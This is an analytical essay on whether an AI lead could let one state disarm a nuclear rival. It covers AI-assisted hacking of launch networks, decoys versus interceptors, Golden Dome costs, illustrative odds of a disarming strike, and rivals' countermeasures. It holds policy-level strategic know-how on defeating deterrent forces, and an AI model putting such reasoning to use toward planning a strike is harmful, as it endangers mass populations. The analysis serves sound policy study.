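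Cyberattack is the least predictable threat, and Winter-Levy considers it the most plausible way for AI to damage command and control. Goldstein and Salib argue that old technology offers some protection, because the first nuclear bombs contained no computers and today's weapons are not connected to networks, so a hacker has no direct way in. Goldstein and Salib do not make the same claim about the systems that transmit launch orders. Hays writes that old analogue equipment is less exposed to some kinds of cyberattack, but that connecting it to digital systems creates new weak points. Modernising a command system may therefore speed it up but also make it easier to hack.

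Attackers would still face the problems that Winter-Levy lists. Launch networks are probably among the best defended that any state has, and they use several kinds of software and communication. Attackers would need to stay inside them undetected for a long time, and if they were discovered, the intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear attack. They also could not test their software on the real network. They would have to build a copy, which would be only as accurate as their knowledge of a secret system.

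As an illustration, if a launch order could travel over five independent channels and an attacker had a 90 percent chance of blocking each one, the attacker would block all five about 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). With a 50 percent chance per channel, it would succeed only about 3 percent of the time. A flaw shared by several channels would greatly improve the attacker's odds, and AI is quickly getting better at finding such flaws.

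### What AI hacking has shown so far

The two 2026 cases of AI hacking described earlier, the search for bugs in Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, involved ordinary software and networks. Together they are good evidence that AI can find flaws in code it can examine and exploit them outside a laboratory.

Firefox is unusually convenient to test, however, because its source code is public and anyone can run a copy and attack it repeatedly without being noticed. Hugging Face can be reached over the internet. An attacker might not have the code of a foreign launch network, know which version was in use, or have any connection to the equipment. Neither case shows whether an AI could stay hidden in such a network for months, or make several separate channels fail within the same few minutes.

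The lack of a public demonstration doesn't show that launch networks are safe, because a government that had broken into one would keep it secret. The Firefox result also suggests how a lead in AI might matter. Defenders can examine their own code, which gives them an advantage over an attacker who has to guess at it. But if the best American model could find flaws that the best Chinese model missed, Chinese engineers would not know to fix them. Nobody outside government can say how many such flaws exist in launch networks, or whether exploiting them would stop a launch or only delay it.

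### Three phases of interception

A defending country can try to destroy a ballistic missile at three stages of its flight.

| Phase | Time available | Advantage for the defence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3–5 minutes | The missile is bright, and its warheads and decoys are still on board | The launch usually happens over hostile territory |
| Midcourse, while the warheads coast through space | About 20 minutes | One site can protect a very large area | Decoys |
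| Terminal, as the warheads re-enter the atmosphere | Under 30 seconds | Air slows light decoys, so the warheads stand out | Each battery protects only a small area |

Decoys work in midcourse because space has almost no air to slow anything down. A light balloon and a heavy warhead released together follow nearly the same path, and the balloon can imitate the warhead's heat and radar reflection. A decoy usually costs much less than the interceptor fired at it.

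AI could compare data from many sensors to pick out the real warheads. But it would need reliable examples of the other country's decoys, and Winter-Levy expects rivals to hide them or change their missile tests to mislead the software. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse to vaporise a little of its surface. The escaping vapour would push a decoy balloon off course much more than a warhead. American researchers studied this in the 1980s, but no such weapon went into production.

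The United States relies on 44 midcourse interceptors in Alaska and California, and Pimpale gives each one a 55 percent chance of destroying a warhead. If the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, and their failures were independent, it would stop about 96 percent of the warheads it targeted (1 − 0.45^4). But it could then engage only 11 warheads, while a single Borei-class submarine carries at least 64, and there would still be a 37 percent chance that at least one of those 11 got through.

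A group of physicists examined how well these defences would work against North Korea's missiles for the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment*, they did not expect the midcourse system to protect reliably within 15 years against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. The two documents are not fully independent, because Laura Grego helped lead the study and also works for the Union. Russia and China could launch far more missiles than North Korea and have better decoys. However, the 15-year outlook has the same weakness as the forecasts about submarines, because AI might make research much faster.

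### Golden Dome

Donald Trump ordered a much larger defence in January 2025, which he later named Golden Dome. Its most ambitious part would put interceptors in orbit to hit missiles in the boost phase, before they could release decoys. To reach a missile within three to five minutes, an interceptor must orbit only 300 to 500 km above the Earth. At that height it circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and spends most of each orbit far from any particular launch site, so most interceptors are out of position at any moment.

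SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that engaging just ten missiles launched almost at once would take 7,800 satellites. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years before drag from the thin upper atmosphere brought it down. The United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year, at a cost of about $35 billion. A Borei-class submarine could fire its 16 missiles at roughly one a minute, so a full salvo might exceed what the system could handle, unless more satellites came into range while the submarine was firing.

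The budget office estimates that the whole Golden Dome system would cost 1.2 trillion dollars over 20 years, while the Pentagon's figure is 185 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, replied that the budget office "is not estimating what I'm building", according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. The budget office also said that even the 1.2 trillion dollar system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

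Trump wanted Golden Dome finished before he left office, but MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* gives 2035 as the expected date. Twelve companies are developing prototypes of the space-based interceptors under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion, and Guetlein has told lawmakers that the interceptors will not go into production if they cost too much. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the system is meant to do less than stop a full Russian or Chinese attack. Lamb and Grego, who both helped lead the American Physical Society's study, reject the project altogether in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026).

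A defence that could stop only a few missiles would do little against an intact Russian arsenal but would be valuable after a first strike that had destroyed nearly all of it. Russian planners therefore have reason to worry about Golden Dome even if they are told it is meant for North Korea.

### Could AI make interceptors cheap?

Pimpale agrees that present defences are grossly inadequate, but he thinks the obstacle is cost rather than physics. He expects AI to do most of the design, software and electronics work, and to cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to about $3 million. Each interceptor would sit in a silo that now costs about $21 million, and AI would do little to make concrete and construction cheaper. He proposes grouping interceptors in batteries to share that cost, and putting many small kill vehicles, the parts that collide with warheads, on each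 rocket.

His estimate for space is bolder. He assumes that stopping ten missiles fired from one place would take 100,000 interceptors in orbit, each weighing about a tonne. Launching them would cost 10 billion dollars if reusable rockets bring the price down to 100 dollars a kilogram, and building them would cost another 10 billion if each interceptor costs 100,000 dollars. The total of 20 billion would be about 2.5 percent of annual US defence spending.

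Both prices are guesses about the future. At the current launch price of about 1,600 dollars a kilogram, launch alone would cost 160 billion dollars. Analysts told Albon (2025), in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, that the price of the interceptors matters even more. The budget office's figure of 22 million dollars per satellite is more than 100 times Pimpale's price, even with his launch cost included. At 22 million each, 100,000 would cost 2.2 trillion dollars, and replacing a fifth of them would cost another 440 billion each year. Pimpale also calculates that Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the 1980s for interceptors in orbit, would have cost about 0.9 to 1.5 million dollars per interceptor in today's money, still roughly ten times what he expects with AI.

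The budget office estimates that intercepting ten missiles would take 7,800 satellites, which is more optimistic than Pimpale's estimate. At his prices, those satellites would cost less than 2 billion dollars to build and launch. Even if AI cut the price only tenfold, to 2.2 million dollars each, they would cost about 17 billion dollars, which the United States could easily afford. Pimpale's argument could therefore hold without his most extreme figures, but it does require AI to make factories produce reliable interceptors cheaply, which he names as the main technical uncertainty. He expects construction to take three to five years and to be visible to the country the system is aimed at.

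Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy mentions Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo, and weapons smuggled into the target country in advance. Pimpale doubts that Poseidon works. Goldstein and Salib raise the possibility that a weaker state would threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, because enough explosions might cause a global nuclear winter. An opponent might not believe the threat, since carrying it out would be suicidal, but missile defences could not prevent the detonation.

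### Is Israel's defence against Iran a fair comparison?

The reported interception of 99 percent of an Iranian attack on Israel in April 2024, which Aschenbrenner cites as evidence, is weaker support than it looks. He describes the attack as 300 missiles, but by the Israeli military's count it was about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles. The drones took hours to arrive, and fighter aircraft could shoot them down on the way. Most of what Iran launched was therefore much easier to stop than any ballistic missile, and a few of the ballistic missiles hit an Israeli air base.

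An intercontinental warhead arrives about twice as fast as a missile fired from Iran at Israel, and may come with decoys. The United States is also more than 400 times as large as Israel. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that Israeli and American missile defense results against Iran are no evidence that Golden Dome would succeed.

Iran's next attack, in October 2024, was a better test because it used about 180 ballistic missiles and no drones. Satellite images showed some 30 impacts at Nevatim air base alone. Israel may have let some missiles through because they threatened little of value, so its defences did not necessarily fail against one missile in six. But no government could accept 30 nuclear explosions on those grounds.

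Aschenbrenner's forecast of thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile is a stronger argument, because the defense could then work even if each interceptor usually missed. A thousand interceptors with a one in ten chance each would almost certainly destroy a missile if their failures were independent, but they would all miss if they followed the same decoy.

### How the odds combine

The following example is illustrative and doesn't estimate any country's real abilities. Suppose that a country has 300 hidden warheads, and that the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none survives is about 5 percent (0.99^300). If the attacker's missile defence then stops 90 percent of the survivors, each of the original warheads has a one in a thousand chance of landing. The chance that at least one lands is

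1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1)^300 ≈ 26 percent

The table shows how the result changes with better or worse performance.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Share of survivors the defence stops | Warheads that land, on average | Chance that at least one lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 99% | none | 3 | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.03 | 3% |

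If the attacker also had an even chance of blocking every launch order, the 26 percent risk would fall to 13 percent. To reduce the risk to 1 percent without blocking any orders, the attacker would need to destroy about 99.97 percent of the warheads and stop nine in ten of the rest.

The formula assumes that each warhead survives or is destroyed independently, but warheads are destroyed or survive in groups. Suppose the 300 warheads are on five submarines, with 60 on each, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine. It would destroy all five about 95 percent of the time, so the chance that any warhead lands falls from 26 percent to about 5. But if it missed one submarine, 60 warheads would survive, about six would get through a defence that stopped 90 percent, and the attacker would lose several cities. The average number that land is still 0.3.

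Mistakes that affect the whole operation are worse for the attacker. Suppose there were a one in ten chance that decoys had fooled its tracking software and that half of the 300 warheads survived. About 15 would then get through the missile defence, so the risk of retaliation could not fall much below 10 percent, however well the strike worked in the other nine cases. The missile defence might also fail as a whole if, for instance, one kind of decoy deceived every interceptor. More warheads or interceptors of the same type do little against an error they all share.

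The attacker would also have to know its success rate. To be 95 percent confident that a method works at least 99 percent of the time, it would need 299 successful trials in a row. It could not run these trials against the real opponent. An AI could run many simulations, but they would all share any wrong assumption about the opponent's forces.

### How much risk leaders have accepted

In October 1962 John F. Kennedy considered an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that the military could destroy at most 90 percent of the known missiles. Kennedy chose a blockade instead. He had other reasons too, including fear of what the Soviet Union would do in Berlin. But even though the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, the few missiles that might survive in Cuba counted heavily against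 attacking.

McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later argued in *Foreign Affairs* (1969) that political leaders would see in advance that any decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities would be a catastrophic blunder. American restraint at other times fits Bundy's view. Pimpale notes that the United States could have won a nuclear war in the 1950s with relatively little harm to itself, but its leaders recoiled from the number of people it would kill. He also writes that a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States didn't try, although moral objections and doubts about the assumptions may explain this as well as fear of retaliation.

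Leaders have accepted larger risks when they hoped the other side would back down. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, but still went ahead with the blockade. The blockade left Khrushchev a way out, however, while an opponent's surviving commanders would have little reason to hold back after a failed first strike. Pimpale also thinks that countries already at war, and authoritarian governments, might be willing to absorb more damage than a democracy at peace. A democracy considering a surprise attack to constrain a rival would be among the least willing to absorb such damage.

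AI might make a leader more confident in an estimate of where an enemy's nuclear weapons are without making the estimate more reliable. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Analysts could check some of the locations by other means, and the president might be impressed if all of those were correct. But that check would not reveal a submarine the system had missed.

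## Would China and Russia have time to restore their deterrent?

An attacker that learned to track submarines or stop missiles cheaply would keep that advantage only until its rival changed its forces. During the Cold War, American forces could follow many Soviet missile submarines. The Soviet navy eventually built much quieter ones, helped by naval secrets that John Walker, an American sailor, began selling to Moscow in the late 1960s. The American advantage had lasted for years, partly because the Soviet navy didn't know how well the Americans could hear its submarines.

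AI could open a similar gap. Its length would depend on how quickly the attacker could turn a discovery into working weapons and how quickly the rival could respond.

### From discovery to weapon

If an American AI system designed a cheap interceptor for use in orbit, engineers would still have to test prototypes, and companies would need factories to make thousands of interceptors, and rockets to launch them. Crews and commanders would have to practise using the system alongside the missiles and submarines that would carry out the strike. Finally, a president would have to believe that everything would work the first time, against an opponent nobody had ever attacked in this way.

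The table estimates how much time AI could save on a large system of new hardware. The times are illustrative assumptions, not figures from a real programme.

| Step | Without advanced AI | With advanced AI | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 years | 6 months | Measuring real oceans, missiles and decoys |
| Testing | 3 years | 18 months | Flights, sea trials and repairs after failures |
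| Factories | 3 years | 18 months | Buildings, machine tools and skilled workers |
| Production and deployment | 5 years | 2 years | Materials, rocket launches and shipbuilding |
| Training | 2 years | 6 months | Exercises with real crews and commanders |
| Confidence | No fixed time | No fixed time | The attacker cannot test against the rival's hidden forces |

If each step began when the last one ended, the programme would take 17 years without advanced AI and six with it. Advanced AI would make design eight times as fast, but the whole programme less than three times as fast. A government could build the factories during testing and train the crews during deployment, which would cut the programme to 12 years without advanced AI and four with it. Four years is within Pimpale's estimates of two to four years for a surveillance system and three to five for missile defences.

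Weapons programmes often fall behind schedule. Russia planned to introduce the Sarmat, its replacement for the SS-18 missile, in 2018. A failed test in September 2024 badly damaged the launch silo, and Kristensen and colleagues found no Sarmat on combat duty in March 2026. Better AI might have caught the fault before the test, but it would do much less to speed up rebuilding a silo.

Some advances would need no new hardware. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States could use AI to analyse intelligence it already collects, and that its rivals might not notice. New sensors across the ocean or a large missile defence would be visible, giving rivals time to respond. Software is therefore the most worrying route, but it cannot analyse images that no satellite has taken or make a missile fly faster. An attacker would probably need new hardware too, and its rival could begin to respond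 when that hardware appeared.

### Would AI make attack cheaper than defence?

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a rival might see the threat and still be unable to afford a response. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The key measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of an extra weapon with the cost of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million, the country with the missiles can always outbuild a defence that needs a $10 million interceptor to stop each one, but the defence wins easily if the interceptor costs only $100,000.

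But a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut that Pimpale predicts would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. That would be enough only if one interceptor could stop each missile. If it took four, or if the missile carried good decoys, adding missiles would still be cheaper than intercepting them. Even at equal prices, the United States could outspend Russia, but it would find outspending China much harder.

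The forecast of a tenfold cut is also uncertain. Pimpale examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, and another 21 or 22 percent on overheads such as finance, legal work and sales. He expects AI to do most of this work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to building and launching the rockets, including materials, components and technicians' wages. If AI eliminated the cost of research, development and overheads, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require removing about 68 to 80 percent of the cost of building and launching.

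Pimpale says his forecast doesn't depend on progress in robotics. He points out that components can cost far more than their parts. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Manufacturers make few star trackers, so the price of each includes a large share of the research and testing costs. AI could make such components much cheaper. But a factory making 100,000 interceptors would already spread its research costs over all of them, so AI would save less on each one. The evidence is stronger for a large fall in cost than for a tenfold one.

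### Cheaper answers

A rival can respond to interceptors without building a missile for each one. China's three new silo fields in the north have 320 silos, and an attacker that couldn't tell which ones held missiles would have to target them all. At two warheads per silo, that would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. Empty silos therefore work as decoys, even if China didn't build them for that purpose, and they cost much less than silos with missiles and warheads.

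The table compares the main answers. The times for decoys and patrols are rough judgements.

| Answer | How soon it could help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loading stored warheads (Russia) | Days for bombers, months for submarines, years for land-based missiles | Adds no new launchers |
| More silos and mobile launchers | Several years | Satellites can see the silos |
| Decoys and camouflage | Weeks to months | Better sensors may see through them |
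| Longer submarine patrols | Months, if boats and crews are ready | Maintenance, noise and trust in the crews |
| Launch on warning | At once in Russia; China is still building its warning system | A false alarm could start a war |
| New kinds of delivery system | A decade or more | Unreliable, and few in number |
| The rival's own AI | Depends on the gap in models and chips | Weakest when the gap is largest |

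Adding warheads takes longer if a country lacks the material for them. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons in 2023, perhaps enough for around 1,000 warheads. Two new reactors in Fujian could by some estimates produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for some 80 warheads by the common rule of thumb of about four kilograms each. China says the reactors are civilian, and the first was still undergoing tests in early 2025.

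The silo fields indicate how quickly China can respond. Construction began in March 2020, and about five years later, by the Pentagon's count, roughly a third of the silos held missiles. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that didn't work properly. That spring, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs. China can dig hundreds of silos in a few years, but it needs longer to turn them into a reliable force.

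Longer patrols would need less construction, but Chinese leaders would have to trust submarine crews with nuclear warheads at sea, out of easy reach of Beijing. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that the submarines already carry warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed it. Xi Jinping has purged many senior officers, including leaders of the force that operates China's land-based missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues think he is unlikely to hand over warheads in normal times. He might do so if he believed that missiles in their garrisons were no longer safe.

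China already practises firing quickly, and the Pentagon says China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. In an exercise in November 2021, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. It is unclear from the report of the exercise whether the battalion had nuclear weapons. An attacker could respond with the fast submarine-launched missiles that Pimpale describes, which would leave China very little time to decide.

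A rival's AI would help it most against hacking, because it could find flaws in the rival's launch network before an attacker did. This defense is least useful when the gap between the two sides' models is widest. According to SIPRI, it is becoming less clear how far states are building AI into nuclear command and control.

### What China and Russia have done since 2025

China has continued to build up its nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks China has replaced the older missiles on its submarines with the longer-range JL-3. Kristensen and colleagues report that China is building more submarines of the current type and a new class, the Type 096, and has again given some bombers a nuclear role. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired what was probably an older JL-2 missile more than 7,200 km into the Pacific, the first test at that missile's full range. But the Pentagon said in 2025 that China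 was producing warheads more slowly than in previous years.

Russia has concentrated on showing that its new delivery systems work. It says that on 21 October 2025 the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed cruise missile, flew 14,000 km in 15 hours. That would average about 930 km/h, roughly the speed of an airliner. According to CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, Norway confirmed that the missile took off from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. Global Security Review notes that the missile's long range lets it take an unpredictable route around missile defences.

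Russia tested its Poseidon torpedo at the end of the same month. Grey Dynamics' *Signal and Substance* counts one submarine in service that can carry it, and a second that Russia launched in November 2025 and hopes to commission by the end of 2026. At the reported speed of 110 km/h, a Poseidon would take more than two and a half days to travel 7,000 km. That delay would make it a poor weapon for a surprise attack but would matter less for retaliation.

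Both weapons could threaten American cities while bypassing ballistic missile defences, but it is less certain that they would work. The Burevestnik had nearly a dozen failed tests before 2025, and seven people died in an attempt to recover one from the sea. Desyatnikov (2026) argues in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* that the recent demonstrations exposed a widening gap between Russian propaganda and what the weapons can do. However, the Sarmat flew successfully in May 2026, for the first time in four years.

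Russia's more ordinary modernisation has had mixed results. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that new Yars missiles, a submarine and Tu-160M bombers entered service in 2025, but the share of weapons built since the Soviet period fell from 95 to 92 percent.

In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented the new Burevestnik and Poseidon weapons as an answer to the 2002 American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu et al., 2025) dates the start of their development to around the 2010s and gives evading American missile defences as a main purpose. The response to this known threat has been slow. By early 2026, more than 20 years after the withdrawal, Russia still hadn't deployed the Burevestnik.

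China's government says less and has barely acknowledged the silo fields. In a late 2025 white paper, it said it keeps its forces at the minimum that national security requires. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead US Strategic Command, told Congress that China and Russia are developing weapons to defeat American missile defences, according to The Washington Times (2025). That is an American reading of Chinese motives. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks Beijing built up its arsenal largely because it believed that looking weak was inviting American assertiveness, Semafor reports.

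Neither government gives AI as a reason for these programmes in the official statements that Kristensen and colleagues quote. AI is unlikely to be the main cause, since both countries began most of the programmes before 2022. But more launchers and new routes to American cities would still help against an attacker with better AI.

### How long would the lead have to last?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that countermeasures might come too late. Each new nuclear technology of the Cold War arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt. If the United States had obtained a complete force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been tempted to strike before Moscow could diversify its forces. An AI that took over military research might produce a similarly sudden advance.

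The same essay nevertheless concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China. China has its own AI industry, and American doubts about a first strike would give it time to strengthen its forces, deepening those doubts. Even if the United States built Golden Dome in three years, the Trump administration's optimistic estimate, Beijing would have time to add warheads.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani compare how fast AI gives one state an advantage with how fast others adapt. Armed forces would have to test a new system, rewrite their plans and change how their organisations work, so Winter-Levy expects the military advantage to arrive well after the technical breakthrough. The defender's bureaucracy would face delays too, but the defender only has to make success doubtful, while the attacker must prepare a complex operation that works almost perfectly. Winter-Levy accepts that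 there could be dangerous periods if AI improved very quickly or governments responded slowly.

A simple model shows how long a lead would have to be. Let A be the time the attacker needs to turn a discovery into a working disarming capability. Let L be its lead in AI, and B the time the rival needs to restore its deterrent after catching up. In the worst case for the rival, it can do nothing useful until it has caught up, and it becomes vulnerable only if

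L + B > A

The vulnerability then lasts for L + B − A. If the attacker needs four years and the rival needs two, there is no vulnerability with a two-year lead, and it lasts one year with a three-year lead.

| Attacker's time to build | Lead needed if the rival responds in 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | more than 1 year | any lead | no lead needed |
| 3 years | more than 2 years | more than 1 year | any lead |
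| 4 years | more than 3 years | more than 2 years | more than 1 year |
| 5 years | more than 4 years | more than 3 years | more than 2 years |

Anthropic estimates that the American lead over China was at least several months in May 2026 and could perhaps reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 with better policy, which the company campaigns for. A six-month lead would be long enough in three of the table's twelve cases, and a two-year lead would be long enough in six. The attacker would also need some of that time to check its information and decide to strike.

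The model favours the attacker by assuming that the rival waits for better AI. China could add decoys, launchers and patrols as soon as it noticed the American programme. But the model also assumes that the rival eventually catches up. If AI speeds up AI research, as Amodei fears, a one-year lead could keep growing. China would then have to rely on countermeasures that don't need advanced AI, and Pimpale expects each new silo to cost China more than the leader would spend to defeat it.

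A lead in AI models also differs from a lead in weapons. If China got a comparable model 18 months later but built missiles and launchers faster, it might not fall behind in deployed weapons. Kristensen and colleagues cite a CNN finding that sites connected with Chinese missile production and the missile force have grown by 21 million square feet (about two million square metres) since early 2020. The United States has not yet deployed the tracking satellites and space-based interceptors it is developing. It could also gain a lead in weapons without leading in AI, for instance by finishing Golden Dome with current technology.

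### Russia's separate problem

Russia has so little frontier AI that it may never close the American lead, and a response that depended on catching up would come too late. But Russia starts with far more deployed warheads than China, and it has many ways to respond that don't need advanced AI. It has equipped at least five divisions of mobile missiles with a laser called Peresvet to cover their movements, possibly by blinding spy satellites. It is also developing a missile, the Yars-M, that would release its warheads earlier in flight, giving defences less time to destroy the missile while it still carries them all.

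Russia's main difficulty is industrial capacity. It has been loading only about two new missiles a year into the silos at Kozelsk, and the war in Ukraine competes for the same factories. In his annual interviews in 2024 and 2025, the commander of its land-based missile force did not mention the new mobile missile he had earlier promised. Russia could get through a few dangerous years with the weapons it has, but it might struggle to keep pace with a rival whose AI kept improving for decades.

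*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that Russia's economy and armed forces will become obsolete unless another country gives it chips and advanced models. Nuclear weapons would be almost its only remaining source of influence, and it might collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did, even if no one disarmed it. Russia can already download models that Chinese companies publish, but it would need many more chips to make full use of them. China would have a strong reason to supply chips and advanced models if it believed the United States could disarm Russia, because the same American forces could threaten China's smaller arsenal.

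## If nuclear deterrence holds, what can an AI lead still achieve?

Suppose American AI becomes much better than anything China or Russia has, but both countries keep enough hidden missiles to destroy dozens of American cities. A coalition of democracies could out-invent them and win some battles, but it could not threaten the survival of either government without risking its own cities. What the lead could still achieve would depend largely on how much each side cared about the matter in dispute.

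### Stakes and nerves

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how a country could gain from a nuclear threat that would be suicidal to carry out. A government can put its forces on alert, or send troops to a place where fighting might get out of control, and so raise the risk of nuclear war for both sides until one gives way, without threatening to start one on purpose. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that when both sides can retaliate, resolve matters more in such contests than military superiority. Winter-Levy, who applies these ideas to AI, told 80,000 Hours that the "balance of nerves" matters more than the balance of power.

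The earlier calculation about attacking China can be adapted to show why. If a government gains V when it stands firm and the other side gives way, and suffers damage D in a nuclear war, standing firm is worthwhile as long as the risk of war, r, is small enough:

r < V / (V + D)

Suppose China and the United States would each lose 100 in a nuclear war, and the disputed issue is worth 10 to China and 2 to the United States. China should accept a risk of war of up to about 9 percent, and the United States only about 2 percent. If the risk reached 5 percent, the United States should give way, even if its drones were ten times better. The numbers are illustrative, and real governments misjudge both the risk and each other's stakes.

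Better drones can change which side has to raise the risk of nuclear war. If they sink a Chinese invasion fleet, Beijing must either accept the failure or take a step that makes nuclear war more likely. Washington faces the same choice if Chinese troops already hold Taipei. Schelling thought the side that had to take the next dangerous step was at a disadvantage, and an AI lead could often put China or Russia in that position. But a government with enough at stake may take the step anyway.

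Safety from nuclear war can also make smaller wars more likely, because two governments that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may each feel freer to start a limited fight. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, recount how, in March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, an island in a border river, and killed about thirty soldiers. The Soviet Union had a much larger nuclear arsenal, but Mao Zedong probably did not consider this, because he thought the stakes were too small for a serious crisis. Soviet leaders were shocked, feared a larger invasion, and made nuclear threats within months.

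Nobody would believe that the United States would launch nuclear missiles over a blackout that hackers caused in Ohio, so it needs to be able to stop such attacks or restore the power quickly. Better AI could help with both, which is a reason to want an AI lead for defence. Using AI this way would not threaten anything that Beijing or Moscow would risk a nuclear war to keep.

### Do stronger countries get their way?

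The hope that military superiority would make Beijing accept terms depends on compellence, which means forcing another state to do what one wants. Researchers have tested a related claim, that nuclear weapons help a state compel others. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. Some demands came from several states at once, so the episodes included 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force.

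| Measure | Challengers with nuclear weapons | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% (challengers without nuclear weapons) |
| Threats that succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% (all other cases) |
| Predicted success, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% (challengers without nuclear weapons) |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% (challengers without nuclear weapons) |

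The gap between 29 and 41 percent is not statistically significant once the model accounts for other factors, so the data show neither an advantage nor a handicap from nuclear weapons. The result was the same when the researchers took arsenal size into account, counted partial compliance as success, or included only cases after 1945.

Harder demands do not appear to explain why nuclear states do badly. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other states. The United States failed to make North Korea release the crew of the *Pueblo*, a captured spy ship, in 1968, and Iran release the embassy hostages in 1979, although neither concession would have endangered the government that made it.

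The study provides little direct evidence about China and Russia as targets. Only four of the roughly 40 failed threats were against countries that also had nuclear weapons: three Soviet threats against China and one Indian threat against Pakistan. The other failures may be even more discouraging for someone who expects an AI lead to produce obedience. The United States was vastly stronger than Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 1990, but both refused its demands. It then got its way by fighting, which it could not do against a country with a second-strike capability.

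Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached the opposite conclusion about nuclear weapons. He examined 20 crises between nuclear states (52 observations) and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail. The usual explanation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), is that the weaker side would fare worse in a nuclear war and so has more reason to back down. In the model above, superiority reduces D for the stronger side.

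The dispute is partly about what counts as a victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that Kroenig's data count the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had demanded nothing from Moscow. Kroenig replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that scholars had long used and accepted the data, and that his result held in several different samples. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed the data and found that the result disappeared under other reasonable choices of coding and statistical model. They attribute victories to an assured second strike rather than to nuclear superiority.

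Another post on Duck of Minerva raises a problem for Sechser and Fuhrmann. Suppose strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and targets accept half of each group's demands. The success rates are then equal, but the strong states gain three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data on stakes make this less likely, but their measure is too coarse to rule it out. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that studies disagree because crises work in different ways, so the choice of cases affects the result.

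Downes and Glaser criticise both camps for studying crises in which nobody made a nuclear threat. They found only ten threats since 1945 that combined a demand for change with an explicit or implied nuclear threat, and they count three as successes:

- The United States helped to force Japan's surrender in 1945.
- The United States got Soviet missiles out of Cuba in 1962, but promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.
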